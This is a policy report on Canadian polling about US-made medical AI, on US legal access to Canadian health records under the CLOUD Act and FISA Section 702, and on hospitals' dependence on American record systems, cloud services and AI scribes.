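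Many people's privacy fears are also about hackers. The consultancy EY (2026) found that 71% of Canadians worry about someone hacking or breaching AI systems, the most common of the concerns it asked about. In the Liaison Strategies poll, 52% were very concerned that AI in hospitals would make records more vulnerable to hackers. These fears could make people uncomfortable with an American tool, but they would also apply to a Canadian one, since criminals can break into servers in either country.

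Support for digital independence is weaker when it means building infrastructure. Wealth Professional's *Canadians back tougher AI oversight but doubt governments can keep pace* covers a June 2026 poll by the Angus Reid Institute, a non-profit pollster. In the poll, 46% thought Canada needed its own AI infrastructure to keep digital services under Canadian control, while 25% disagreed. Enthusiasm dropped sharply when the data centres would be near respondents' homes. The gap between this 46% and the 80% who want health data kept in Canada suggests that many of the 80% haven't thought about what that requires.

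### Distrust of technology companies

The most common worry in any of these polls is that private technology corporations will profit too much from the public health system, which Liaison Strategies found concerned 83% of Canadians. The question, as the firm describes it, didn't mention the companies' nationality. If both this figure and the 68% hold for the whole country, at least half of Canadians have both worries (83 + 68 − 100 = 51).

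Other polls found similar distrust, also without asking about a specific country. EY reports that only 39% of Canadians trust companies to protect their data when AI uses it. The Angus Reid Institute (2026) found in its June poll that 68% wanted Canadian governments to regulate AI and technology companies heavily, even if that slowed development, while 16% would let the companies regulate themselves. A Canadian start-up selling software to hospitals would face some of this distrust too.

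Still, part of the distrust of large companies may come from the quarrel itself. The CanTrust Index is an annual poll by the public relations firm Proof Strategies, which surveyed 1,501 people online in January, according to Narcity's *Canadians' trust in public institutions is up* (2026). CKOM, a radio station in Saskatoon, reports that trust in large corporations fell from 33% to 27% in a year, while trust in small and medium companies rose from 40% to 45% and trust in governments from 36% to 40%. A general loss of trust in business would not explain the rise for smaller companies. Some respondents may have taken "large corporations" to mean large American companies, although, as reported, they weren't asked which companies they had in mind.

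Britain's dispute over Palantir is a useful test because it began before the tariffs, in a country that had no comparable quarrel with the US government. Palantir is an American data-analysis company whose early customers included US intelligence agencies. In November 2023, NHS England, which oversees England's public health service, gave a group of companies led by Palantir a seven-year contract, worth up to £330 million, to build the Federated Data Platform. This software brings together information hospitals hold in separate systems, such as waiting lists, beds and operating theatre schedules.

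The British Medical Association, which represents doctors, opposed the choice, as did privacy campaigners. Critics objected to Palantir's work for the American military and immigration authorities, and to the politics of its co-founder Peter Thiel, an early backer of Trump. They also feared that a private company would gain a lasting hold over a public service. NHS England replied that the health service kept control of the data and that Palantir could use them only as instructed.

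So people outside Canada object too, and the objection can arise without a trade war. It is also stronger against some American companies than others. The NHS relies on Microsoft for much of its office software, which has drawn far less protest than Palantir has, though Microsoft is also subject to American law. Palantir handles more sensitive data in a more central role, which may explain some of the difference, but its reputation clearly matters too. English patients and doctors had also fought care.data, a plan to pool family doctors' records, until the NHS abandoned it in 2016, even though no American company was in charge of it.

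The Palantir case is better evidence about organised critics than about ordinary British patients. Still, it makes a trade deal seem less likely to end Canadians' objections, because a deal would not address the British objections to private control and to a supplier's other customers.

### General unease about AI

CIRA found that more Canadians were concerned (56%) than excited (26%) about generative AI, which produces text and images. *Majority of Canadians Asked in Recent Survey Skeptical of Artificial Intelligence* (Strickland, 2026) describes a July Angus Reid poll in which 56% expected AI to create more inequality and 68% rejected the idea that everyone has the same opportunity to benefit from it. The scepticism persisted even though the share using AI several times a day had risen from 10% to 16% since November.

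American opinion gives a rough idea of how uneasy people can be about AI in health care when the tools are domestic. SSRS (2026), a polling firm, surveyed 1,007 American adults in January for a medical centre at Ohio State University. Only 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. Concerns about foreign suppliers or governments can't explain that fall.

However, general opposition to medical AI can't explain most of the Canadian result, because at least 43 of the 68 percentage points come from people who support AI in diagnosis.

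Some of those supporters may dislike having no say in the choice of tool. A person who asks ChatGPT about a rash has chosen an American product, whereas the survey asked about tools that the health system would choose for them. This would help explain why so many Canadians use AI for their health while objecting to American tools in hospitals. EY found that 55% use it for health information, symptom checking or readings from wearable devices. Kikuchi found a similar wish for control in the United States, where 63% would like more say over whether AI is used in their health care.

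### The missing comparison

Nobody can tell how much of the 68% is specifically about the United States without results for the same question about Canadian, European or Chinese tools. Santis Health's overview page lists no such results, and none of the other polls described here included such a question about medical AI. People in Bloomberg's security poll could name any country, but only one. Someone who named the United States might be even less willing to let a Chinese company handle their medical records.

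The nearest substitute is a question about shopping. CIRA's *Trends in Internet Use and Attitudes* (2026) found that 73% of Canadians were comfortable buying from a Canadian retail website and 42% from an American one, which leaves 27% who were not comfortable with Canadian sites and 58% who were not comfortable with American ones. If everyone in the first group is also in the second, nearly half of the people uncomfortable with American sites were uncomfortable with Canadian ones too, so their reluctance wasn't about the sites being American. This result can't be applied directly to hospitals, because buying from American websites also involves customs duties and exchange rates. The survey also drew on an online panel of internet users, who may be more at ease with buying online than other Canadians. But it shows that a figure for American services can be misleading without a Canadian figure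 to compare it with.

A split-sample experiment would settle most of this. The pollster gives each respondent one version of the question, chosen at random, so the groups differ only in what they read. Any difference between their answers that is larger than chance would produce must then come from the wording. The table lists six versions, with invented results to show how to subtract one group's result from another's.

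| Who makes the AI tool | Where patients' data go | Uncomfortable (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| A Canadian hospital | Stay on the hospital's own computers | 30% |
| A large Canadian technology company | Stay on the hospital's own computers | 38% |
| A large French technology company | Stay on the hospital's own computers | 42% |
| A large US technology company | Stay on the hospital's own computers | 55% |
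| A large French technology company | The company's servers in France | 52% |
| A large US technology company | The company's servers in the United States | 68% |

With these numbers, general unease about AI in hospitals would account for 30 points. Having a large company make the tool would add 8, and having a foreign company make it would add another 4. Making the company American instead of French adds 13 points even though no data leave the hospital, which would point to the quarrel between Canada and the United States as a cause. Sending the data to the United States adds the last 13. Since sending data to France adds 10, 10 of those 13 points would reflect worry about foreign servers in general, and only 3 would be about American servers in particular.

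A pollster needs about 360 people in each group, or roughly 2,200 in all, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two versions. That total is about twice the size of the September survey. Detecting a difference as small as the 4 points between the Canadian and French companies would take more than 2,000 people per group, so a realistic experiment could reliably measure only the large effects. The pollster should also ask half the sample about trade first and the other half about health first, to show how much a reminder of the tariffs changes the answers.

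Nanos may already have the data to test whether Canadians object because of the quarrel with the United States or because of general unease about AI. Older Canadians are the most worried about the United States, and Leger found that 77% of people 55 and over favoured restricting American bidders, compared with 66% of those under 35. Yet older people have tended to be slightly more comfortable than younger ones with AI in their care. The quarrel is therefore the likelier cause if discomfort with US-based tools is highest among older respondents, and general unease about AI is likelier if it is highest among the young. If the survey was part of the omnibus, a gap of more than about eight points between these two groups would be hard to explain by chance.

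## Can US authorities obtain Canadian patients' data?

Yes, they can if an American company holds or controls the data. A US court can order the company to hand over a Canadian hospital's files even if the files have never left Canada. Nobody appears to have documented a case involving Canadian health records, but the process is secret enough that one could easily go unnoticed.

### How an order would reach a patient's chart

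Suppose a hospital in Hamilton, Ontario, keeps its records with an American cloud company, on servers in Toronto. US investigators suspect one patient of smuggling prescription opioids across the border, and they want that patient's chart.

1. A prosecutor asks a US judge for a search warrant and has to show probable cause, which means good reason to believe the chart contains evidence of a crime.
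2. Investigators serve the warrant on the company in the United States. No American officer enters Canada, and no Canadian judge sees the request.
3. The company's lawyers check whether it has the chart in its "possession, custody, or control". If so, it must produce a copy or ask the court to cancel or narrow the warrant.
4. An employee copies the file from the Toronto server and sends it to the investigators. They don't have to notify the hospital when they have a warrant, and a court can forbid the company to mention it.

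The phrase "possession, custody, or control" comes from a section that the CLOUD Act of 2018 added to the U.S. Code's *Title 18* (2018), which contains federal criminal law. The section covers companies that offer communication services or computer storage and processing to the public, and it applies wherever the data are stored. Congress passed the act to settle a dispute with Microsoft, which had refused to hand over emails from a server in Dublin and had won in an appeals court in 2016.

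Control therefore replaced location as the deciding factor (Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire, 2020, *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control*). To decide whether a company has control, some US courts ask whether it has a legal right to get the data, and others ask whether it could get them in practice. This difference doesn't affect the Hamilton case, because the files are on the company's own servers. But if an American firm only sold the hospital software to run on the hospital's computers, it would normally have no files to hand over, unless its support staff could log in and a court applied the practical test.

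The Hamilton hospital has data residency because its records are stored in Canada, but it lacks data sovereignty because a foreign court can obtain them without asking anyone in Canada. Genome BC, a non-profit that funds genetics research, notes that the federal government draws the same distinction in its work on cloud services. Respondents in the September survey who took "based in the United States" to mean the company, not the servers, were objecting to the company's location, which is what exposes the records.

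### What the company could argue in court

The CLOUD Act created a new way for companies to challenge a warrant that would force them to break another country's law, but they can't use it when that law is Canadian. Under the U.S. Code, a company has 14 days to file the challenge. It must reasonably believe that the customer is neither American nor living in the United States, and that handing over the data would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying" country. A country qualifies only if it has a data-access agreement in force with the United States and gives companies similar rights in its own courts. Canada has no such agreement, though the United Kingdom and Australia do.

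The company could still argue that the warrant is too broad, or that the judge should respect Canadian law under comity, the courts' practice of giving weight to other countries' laws. Congress expressly left the older comity rules in place. Those rules did not help the Bank of Nova Scotia in the 1980s, when a US grand jury demanded records from its branches in the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands. The bank said local secrecy laws prevented it from handing them over. US courts had power over the bank because it had an office in Miami, and they fined it more than $1.8 million for the delay.

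### Surveillance for foreign intelligence

American intelligence agencies have a separate power under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which requires less evidence about each person.

| | Criminal warrant | Section 702 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Evidence of a crime | Foreign intelligence |
| Possible targets | Anyone | Non-Americans believed to be outside the United States |
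| What a judge approves | Each warrant | A programme of surveillance for up to a year, without naming each target |
| Status | In force | Repealed on 12 June 2026, but existing orders continue |

Congress let Section 702 lapse in June, but surveillance continued because orders already issued stay valid until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. In March, the secret court that oversees the programme reportedly approved a year of surveillance. Companies can challenge the government's demands in that court, which can hold them in contempt if they refuse to obey its orders.

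*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Supporters of the law want to renew it before the new Congress takes office in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. As of mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to do that.

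Whether Congress renews Section 702 matters to Canadians, but the main dispute about it matters little to them. That dispute is over whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points out that such a rule would not cover people outside the United States. If Section 702 ends for good, the government will generally need a court order for each target of this kind of surveillance, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, which very few patients would be.

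The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025. They choose targets by identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers, so the programme is better suited to reading a person's messages than to searching a hospital's database. Most patients' charts have no intelligence value, although a cabinet minister's or a general's might. A 2024 law increased the number of companies that could receive a demand. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute that campaigns for limits on surveillance, testified that the law extended the power to a "dizzying range" of US companies and organisations.

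### The proposed Canada–US agreement

Canada and the United States began negotiating a data-access agreement in March 2022 and had not reached one by August 2026, according to *Chasing Surveillance Powers, Canada Risks the CLOUD Act Deal It Needs* (Salgado, 2026). Under such an agreement, police in each country could send orders directly to companies in the other. They now usually have to ask the other government, and Canadian requests to the United States take roughly three to six months. Salgado, who used to oversee Google's responses to government demands for data, thinks that C-22, a Canadian bill on police powers, could prevent a deal by weakening cybersecurity.

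Citizen Lab's *Canada-U.S. Cross-Border Surveillance Negotiations Raise Constitutional and Human Rights Whirlwind* (2025) urges Canada to reject a cross-border surveillance agreement with the United States, partly because Canadians would have no remedy if American police violated their rights. According to Policy Options (2026), a Canadian policy magazine, the lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, is also concerned that American police could go directly to Canadian companies, bypassing authorisation in Canada.

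An agreement would probably matter less for patients' charts than either side suggests. *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026), a Balsillie Papers report that opposes an agreement, acknowledges that US courts can already order American companies to produce them. An agreement could even help the hospital in Hamilton, because its cloud company might then be able to use the special challenge for conflicts with foreign law. It would create a new risk for records held by purely Canadian companies, which American police can't order to do anything today. Salgado writes that neither country can use these agreements to target the other's people or anyone located there. If a Canadian agreement included that limit, American police could not use it to target most Canadian patients.

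The British experience is weak evidence for either side's view of the risk to Canadians. Under an agreement with the United States, British authorities sent American companies 20,142 orders for data in about two years. Balsillie Papers treats this as large-scale surveillance, and Salgado treats it as proof of how useful an agreement is. But the United States used the agreement far less often to demand data from British companies.

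### What each protection stops

Storing records in Canada keeps them within reach of Canadian courts and regulators and avoids sending them across a border where others might intercept them. But it does not protect them from a warrant served on an American company that controls the server. Even a Canadian-owned data centre may not be enough because, as the NATO Association of Canada notes, it could run an American record system under American terms of service. How exposed the records would be depends on whether the software company can access them.

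Encryption can protect records even on an American company's servers by scrambling them so that only someone with the key, a long secret number, can read them. Cloud companies routinely encrypt stored files but often keep the keys, so they can unscramble a chart when they receive a warrant. If the hospital keeps the only key on its own equipment, the company can hand over only the scrambled chart, account details and connection records. Some services let a hospital manage a key that stays inside the company's system, but this is weaker protection because the company's computers can still use the key. A hospital that holds the only key would lose its charts if it lost the key.

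Encryption helps much less once a hospital uses AI to analyze records, because AI models normally have to process unencrypted data. To have an American company's model check a scan, the hospital must send the scan unencrypted or let the company's computers decrypt it. There are ways to compute on encrypted data, but they are far too slow for large models. Some cloud companies offer processors that decrypt data only inside an isolated area that their staff can't normally see into. This reduces the exposure, but the hospital still has to trust that the chip's maker and the cloud company built the isolation properly.

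The risk therefore depends heavily on how long the AI company keeps the data. If the company deletes the scan and the result within seconds, investigators who later get a warrant for stored data will find nothing. While they seek a warrant, investigators can make the company preserve what it already has for 90 days, and then for another 90. US law also allows orders for live interception, so quick deletion isn't complete protection. A hospital can avoid sending the data to an AI company by running an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on its own computers.

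A Canadian-owned provider with no presence in the United States is largely out of an American court's reach, but many Canadian companies have a presence there. Balsillie Papers gives the examples of BCE, Canada's largest telecommunications company, which bought the American internet provider Ziply Fiber in August 2025, and TELUS, which has more than 1,600 employees in the United States. Balsillie Papers also argues that a New York stock listing or American investors could be enough to expose a Canadian company. That is less certain, because US courts mostly look at what a company itself does in the country. If a Canadian company rents its servers from an American one, investigators can also seek the data from the American company.

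Contract terms can stop a company from training AI on patients' data, which is the other half of what 80% of Canadians asked for in the September survey. The terms work only if the hospital can check compliance, and they need to cover data stripped of names, which companies may otherwise treat as free to use. Lowey (2026), in *Leveraging Canada's rich health data to benefit Canadians and the economy*, describes a conference where Anderson Chuck, who heads the Canadian Institute for Health Information, raised a related problem. His personal view was that an American health-records company should not take AI built from Canadian data and resell it elsewhere, since Canadians had already paid for the data.

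A ban on training AI with patients' data doesn't stop a US court from ordering a company to hand the data over, and neither does a promise of confidentiality. US law also protects companies from lawsuits for handing over data as a warrant requires. A ban may still help prevent voluntary disclosure. With some exceptions, US law forbids cloud companies to volunteer customers' stored files if the companies may use those files only to provide storage or processing. A company with permission to train on the files might be able to argue that this rule doesn't apply to it.

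### What Canadian law requires

Ontario doesn't require hospitals to keep records in the province or in Canada. Its Personal Health Information Protection Act limits when a hospital may disclose a patient's information to someone outside Ontario. It may do so, for example, with the patient's consent or when the patient's care reasonably requires it. Giving records to a supplier that handles them on the hospital's behalf generally counts as use by the hospital, not disclosure, so these limits don't apply. The hospital remains responsible for protecting the records. A regulation under the Act bars technology suppliers from disclosing the information or using it for anything beyond what their service requires, so a US warrant could force a supplier to break Ontario law.

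Quebec has a stricter test. Before a hospital sends health information outside the province, or hires someone outside it to handle the information, it must assess the privacy risks, including how sensitive the information is, how the recipient will protect it and what law applies at the destination. The hospital can go ahead only if the information would be adequately protected, and it needs a written agreement. A hospital sending records to Virginia must therefore consider US law. But the assessment is required when information leaves Quebec, so a hospital might not have to do one if an American company keeps and handles everything in Montreal, even though a US court could still order the company to produce the records.

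British Columbia had a very similar dispute in 2004, when it was hiring the Canadian subsidiary of Maximus, an American company, to run its public health insurance records. A public-sector union warned that US anti-terrorism law could expose the records, and the province responded by requiring public bodies to keep personal information in Canada. It dropped the general requirement in 2021, partly because the rule made it hard to use modern cloud services.

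Trade agreements limit governments' ability to bring back such rules. The North American agreement, CUSMA, bars a government from making companies use servers in its territory as a condition of doing business there. The Pacific agreement, the CPTPP, has a similar ban but allows exceptions for legitimate public policy goals. Neither ban covers government purchasing or information held by or for a government, so a province could probably require Canadian servers when it buys software for its own health agency. A law covering every private clinic would be easier to challenge, though Canada could try to defend it under a general exception for privacy laws. A rule requiring hospitals to hold their own encryption keys would be harder to challenge under these agreements because it doesn't dictate where the servers are.

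Canada and the European Union finished negotiating a digital trade agreement on 30 October 2026. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-European Union Digital Trade Agreement*, it preserves Canada's ability to regulate privacy, public-sector data and government purchasing. Neither side has published the text, and Geist (2026), in *Canada’s First Digital Trade Agreement*, expects publication to take months.

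### How large is the risk?

The best-known case for stronger protection is a 2025 commentary in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* (CMAJ) by Kumanan Wilson, a physician who heads a health research institute in Ottawa, and colleagues. Geist (2025), a law professor and co-author, summarises their argument. Canada's public health plans have produced data on whole populations, which is unusually valuable for developing medical AI. Much of this data is on servers owned by American companies, and the United States might want it for surveillance or for its commercial value. They propose that Canada encrypt health data by design, require that it be stored in Canada, pass a blocking statute and invest in Canadian cloud services.

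Encryption is the most useful of these proposals in the short term. Storing data in Canada adds little protection against a US warrant if an American company controls the servers. Canadian cloud services would address that problem, but Wilson said at the conference Lowey covered that moving off American services would take five to ten years "if we're lucky".

A blocking statute would forbid companies to hand over data to a foreign government without Canadian approval. An American company ordered to hand over data by a US court would then risk a penalty in one country or the other, and the Bank of Nova Scotia's experience suggests that the court might well enforce its order anyway. Still, the statute could encourage companies to design their services so that they can't read the data. It would be more useful if Canada signed an agreement with the United States, because companies could then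 cite the statute in the special challenge.

Cloud companies reply that they resist such demands and that disclosures are very rare. Amazon Web Services wrote in 2025 that, since it began counting in 2020, it had not given the US government any content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. Microsoft promised in December 2025 to challenge US orders for Canadian data. Balsillie Papers argues that such promises are insufficient and cites a Microsoft executive who told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that the company could not guarantee French data would never be given to US authorities. The executive added that this had never happened.

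The US Justice Department says the Constitution strictly limits its reach over foreign companies. Since 2017 it has advised prosecutors to seek an organisation's data from the organisation itself, unless that would harm the investigation. To get data from a Canadian hospital this way, prosecutors would normally go through the Canadian government. The advice makes a secret warrant less likely, but the department can change it at any time.

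Some Canadians worry more about the drawbacks of protecting the data. In *Secondary Use of Health Data in Canada and the European Union*, a senior policymaker says there needs to be "a very compelling reason" to add compliance costs while the economy is under pressure. Wilson also thinks that lack of access to health data does more harm than the potential risk to privacy. Someone who holds that view could still want the data encrypted, but would have little reason to restrict access to it.

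Under current law, the United States is unlikely to obtain all Canadian patients' data, although Wilson warned at the conference that it "could potentially have all our data." A warrant has to specify what investigators are looking for, and a judge should refuse one for a whole hospital's records. Surveillance under Section 702 is also aimed at specific targets. Hackers are probably a bigger threat to most patients than American prosecutors are.

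The risk is more serious for the few people whom American authorities have a reason to investigate. Both state and federal prosecutors can seek these warrants. For instance, if an American travelled to Canada for an abortion, a prosecutor in a state that punishes people who help with abortions might want the clinic's records.

The lack of documented cases is only modestly reassuring, because Amazon's figures cover one company and hospitals can't report orders they never hear about. Provinces could learn more by requiring suppliers to publish how many US orders they receive for Canadian health data. US law allows companies to report even national security demands in broad numerical ranges, although a range that starts at zero doesn't show whether a company received any.

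## How much does Canadian health care depend on US technology?

Canadian hospitals depend heavily on US technology, because American companies supply most of their electronic health record systems and much of the computing behind them. Family doctors' clinics depend on it less, since many keep their charts in Canadian software and buy AI from Canadian companies. However, those companies often rent their servers and AI models from American ones.

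A clinical AI tool has roughly four layers, and each can come from a different company. Patients usually notice only the application, so they may not know that a Canadian product relies on American suppliers.

| Layer | What it does | Some US suppliers | Some alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record system | Keeps patients' charts | Epic, MEDITECH, Oracle Health | TELUS Health and WELL Health (Canadian), mainly in clinics |
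| Cloud | Stores data and runs software on rented computers | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle | ThinkOn and TELUS (Canadian) |
| Model | Turns speech into text, writes notes or reads scans | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Cohere (Canadian), Mistral (French) |
| Application | The product a clinician opens | Solventum | Tali AI and Scribeberry (Canadian), Heidi (Australian) |

### Hospital record systems

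The three main suppliers of hospital record systems are Epic, MEDITECH and Oracle Health, which was called Cerner until Oracle bought it in 2022. Definitive Healthcare's *Top 10 EHR vendors in Canadian hospitals*, a ranking from 2024 or earlier, gives MEDITECH 29.7% of the market, Epic 23.6% and Oracle 9.7%, for a total of 63%. The fourth company on the list, Altera, has belonged to Canada's Constellation Software since 2022, but its products come from an American firm, Allscripts.

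Market researchers disagree about whether MEDITECH or Epic, both American companies, is the largest supplier of electronic health records in Canada. Black Book Research's *Oracle Health Tops Canadian EHR Satisfaction Rankings* put MEDITECH first in 2025, with 38%. But Lagemann and Christensen (2026), in *Global Hospital EHR Market Share 2026*, a report for the research firm KLAS, found that Epic was already ahead in Canada and extended its lead in 2025. The findings may differ because MEDITECH has many small and mid-sized customers, so it would do better in a count of hospitals than in a count of beds.

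Newfoundland and Labrador launched Epic across the province on 25 April 2026, under the name CorCare. According to the provincial medical association's (NLMA) *Update on Transitioning to CorCare*, it replaces MEDITECH and several other systems, so the province went from one American supplier to another. Patients can use it to see their test results, care plans and place on waiting lists, according to NL Health Services (2026), the province's health authority.

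The authority had planned to require community doctors to use CorCare, on terms that would have made them liable for the costs of data breaches. It dropped the requirement and changed the terms after doctors objected (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). In October, the authority's head, Ron Johnson, told Ardis that staff were still adapting to CorCare (Ardis, 2026, *President of NL Health Services says CorCare is Functioning as Designed*). The public can't yet see the full contract with the supplier because the authority withheld parts of it to protect a third party's business interests. The privacy commissioner asked the authority to release whatever was already public and reconsider the rest (Strickland, 2026, *Privacy Commissioner Recommends NLHS Release Details of CorCare Contract*).

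Nova Scotia signed a ten-year, $365 million contract with Oracle Health in 2023. The Government of Nova Scotia expects the system to replace or connect more than 50 others and to serve over 26,000 health professionals (*One Person One Record to Launch Across Central Health Zone*, 2026). The contract works out to about $1,400 per user per year. The system reached the Halifax area in May, and Nova Scotia Health's *Nova Scotia's new health information system* gives 14 November as the start date for the rest of the province. Family doctors there will keep their own software.

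Alberta uses Epic province-wide. Ontario has no single system, but dozens of its hospital networks and other health organisations have separately chosen Epic, including the University Health Network in Toronto and The Ottawa Hospital, as Lowey reports. Nine more Ontario hospitals decided in 2025 to replace MEDITECH with Epic (Pennic, 2026, *KLAS Releases Global Hospital EHR Market Share 2026 Report*). They did so through an arrangement that lets smaller hospitals share a larger neighbour's installation. Sharing is cheaper than buying a separate installation, which makes Epic more attractive to hospitals whose neighbours already have it.

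Other countries rely much less on multinational suppliers. In the KLAS data that Pennic summarises, local and regional companies won 66% of the hospitals that chose a new system in 2025. Language probably explains part of the difference, since a French hospital needs software in French that follows French rules, while most Canadian hospitals can use an American product with fewer changes. Language can't be the whole explanation, because Quebec also chose Epic for its new digital health record.

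### Whose servers hold the data

Hospitals traditionally kept their records on their own computers, but many now use cloud companies. Kumanan Wilson, the Ottawa physician, told CKOM that the major providers (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud) are all American and that many Canadian hospitals store data with them.

Oracle also sells cloud services, so one company can supply both the record system and the servers. North York General Hospital in Toronto moved its Oracle records to Oracle's cloud in April 2025, according to *Canada Electronic Health Records (EHR) Market*, a market-research summary from Knowledge Sourcing Intelligence. Such examples are easier to find than national figures because suppliers like to announce their customers. Some speakers at the conference Lowey covered wanted provinces and hospitals to report regularly on the technology they buy, which would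 show how much they depend on US suppliers.

### Inside a Canadian AI scribe

An AI scribe, which listens to a visit and drafts the clinician's notes, shows how the layers fit together. The Canadian company Scribeberry sells one. Moloo (2025) explained how it works to Alberta's privacy commissioner in *Privacy Impact Assessment*.

A doctor opens the Scribeberry app at the start of a visit. The company's own server in Canada transcribes the conversation without keeping a recording. Scribeberry then sends the text to OpenAI, whose model writes a structured note and sends it back. Scribeberry stores the note on Microsoft's or Google's servers in Canada so that the doctor can check it, copy it into the patient's chart and delete it.

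The seller and the speech-to-text server are therefore Canadian, while the model that writes the note and the servers that store it belong to three American companies. Someone who objects to American tools could reasonably count Scribeberry as either Canadian or American. Moloo says the Microsoft and Google servers are in Canada, but the description of OpenAI's part mentions only a "secure endpoint". OpenAI is subject to US law even if that endpoint is in Toronto.

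Moloo also writes that the information is encrypted and visible only to the clinician. That can't be strictly true while OpenAI's model is processing the text. OpenAI's contract with Scribeberry bars OpenAI from keeping or using the data for anything beyond providing the service. Removing the patient's name first would also help protect their privacy, although a conversation about someone's job, family and illness could still identify the patient.

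Like Scribeberry, other AI scribes depend on US technology. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reports that scribes rely on large language models from companies like OpenAI. Another Canadian scribe, Autochart.ai, keeps its data on Microsoft's servers in Canada.

### How governments buy scribes

Canada Health Infoway offered up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a free AI scribe for a year. In February 2025 it invited companies to apply, and that May it chose nine based on privacy, cybersecurity, ease of use and how well they worked with clinics' record systems. Canada Health Infoway (2025) welcomed the fact that all nine had their headquarters in Canada, but did not describe it as a requirement.

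The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) reports that an outside advisory group set the main requirements and took part in testing and live demonstrations. Most provinces and territories let clinicians choose any of the approved companies, but Nova Scotia chose one for everyone. More than 6,000 clinicians registered within two days of the launch, and more than 10,000 within two weeks.

Neither Canada Health Infoway's announcement nor its portal for clinicians mentions any requirement to keep data in Canada. Infoway tells clinicians on the portal to check for themselves whether a product complies with their province's law. Some of the companies promise Canadian hosting anyway. WELL Health, for instance, describes its scribe as fully hosted and operated in Canada, though this does not establish who owns the servers.

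Ontario's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, keeps a list of approved AI scribes that clinics and hospitals can choose to buy from until April 2028, with an option to extend it by a year. *Tender-20123* requires companies on the list to store and process personal health information in Canada unless they notify the buyer and the user, comply with privacy law, and use a location and cloud provider with security at least as good. Companies may not train their AI on patients' information, even with identifying details removed, except for improvements that solely benefit the clinician using the tool.

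In the September survey, 80% of respondents wanted their health data to stay in Canada and not be used to train AI abroad. Ontario's training rule is stricter than that because it also covers training inside Canada, but its storage rule lets data leave the country if the company gives notice. Supply Ontario's *Vendor Feature Matrix Tender 20123 V2* ticks the requirements each company meets, and the storage requirement includes this exception. A tick therefore doesn't prove that data stay in Canada, so buyers who want to know where the data go have to ask.

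The checks behind the list were also weak. According to the C.D. Howe Institute, the province's auditor general told the working group that Ontario gave security little weight when scoring companies, relied heavily on their own claims and did not require live demonstrations. The auditor recommended independent assessments of companies' security documents. Infoway did better by using testing and demonstrations, although it published no storage rule.

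Ontario's list now has 29 companies and is open to foreign ones. It includes the Canadian arm of the American company Solventum and the Australian company Heidi Health. Heidi is not on Infoway's list, but British Columbia's Provincial Health Services Authority recommends it.

Clinicians can get an AI scribe directly from any company, so government purchasing doesn't control what they use. *AI scribe colossus from Down Under gains foothold in Canada* (Canadian Healthcare Network, 2026) reports that 79% of Heidi's Canadian users were on its free version in January. A rule that applies only when a public body pays for software wouldn't cover any of those users.

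### Building a scribe inside the health system

Alberta Health Services, which runs hospitals in the province, built its own scribe, called Jenkins. Doctors open it from inside the province's Epic system. Almost 1,000 people had used it for more than 80,000 sessions by mid-2026, according to *The AI procurement question hiding in your doctor’s office*, and the team estimated that it cost well under $30 per user per month to run. The team has also published a version called Berta, which anyone can copy, change or sell. *Berta* (2026) describes the cost as a fraction of what commercial scribes charge.

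Jenkins lets the health authority decide where recordings go and how long to keep them, but it still relies on American suppliers. In mid-2026 it ran on a platform from Snowflake, an American data company, and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write notes. A clinic that installs Berta needs an Amazon cloud account.

But because Alberta owns the application, it can replace the model without retraining doctors on a new product, and Jenkins already has other models available. That is a big advantage over a commercial scribe, whose seller chooses the model. The low running cost excludes the salaries of the people who built Jenkins, and few hospitals have a university AI team to build their own. Copying Alberta's work would be cheaper than starting from scratch, but someone would still have to maintain, test and fix the software.

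### Canadian models and computing

Cohere, based in Toronto, is the main Canadian developer of large language models. It sells to businesses and governments and lets customers run its models on their own computers. A hospital that did this could use a Canadian model without sending patients' data to Cohere or to an American cloud company.

Cohere's ownership is only partly Canadian. Two Canadian venture capital firms, Radical Ventures and Inovia Capital, led its funding round in August 2025. The other investors included the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, and the pension plan for Ontario's health-care workers. Minority American investors don't make Cohere an American company, but a buyer who cares about control should ask who could take it over. Provinces' contracts could require suppliers to tell them about a change of ownership and let them leave if they object.

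Some cloud companies are Canadian-owned. ThinkOn sells cloud services to governments, and TELUS opened a data centre for AI in Rimouski, Quebec, in 2025. These companies are much smaller than the American providers and offer fewer ready-made services, so a hospital's software supplier may not support them. TELUS's American operations may also expose it to US courts. The chips in these data centres mostly come from Nvidia, so hospitals would still depend on American hardware, although selling the chips doesn't give Nvidia access to the data they process.

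Public money doesn't always reduce dependence on US technology. In December 2024, the federal government promised Cohere up to $240 million for computing power, which Cohere planned to use at a data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, run by the American company CoreWeave. Canadian universities share publicly funded supercomputers, but these are for research and not set up to run a hospital's software around the clock.

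HealthCareCAN, which represents hospitals and health research institutes, has asked Ottawa to support Canadian data centres and cloud services where hospitals could keep encrypted records. It would rather see Canada apply proven models to the problems patients and clinicians have than race to build bigger ones. This order of priorities seems sensible for health care because a hospital can change models fairly easily, but a lack of Canadian computing would limit where it could run any model.

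### Open-weight models

The most practical way for a hospital to use AI without sending data to anyone is probably to run an open-weight model on its own computers. The developer can't withdraw the copy the hospital already has, though the licence may restrict how the hospital uses it.

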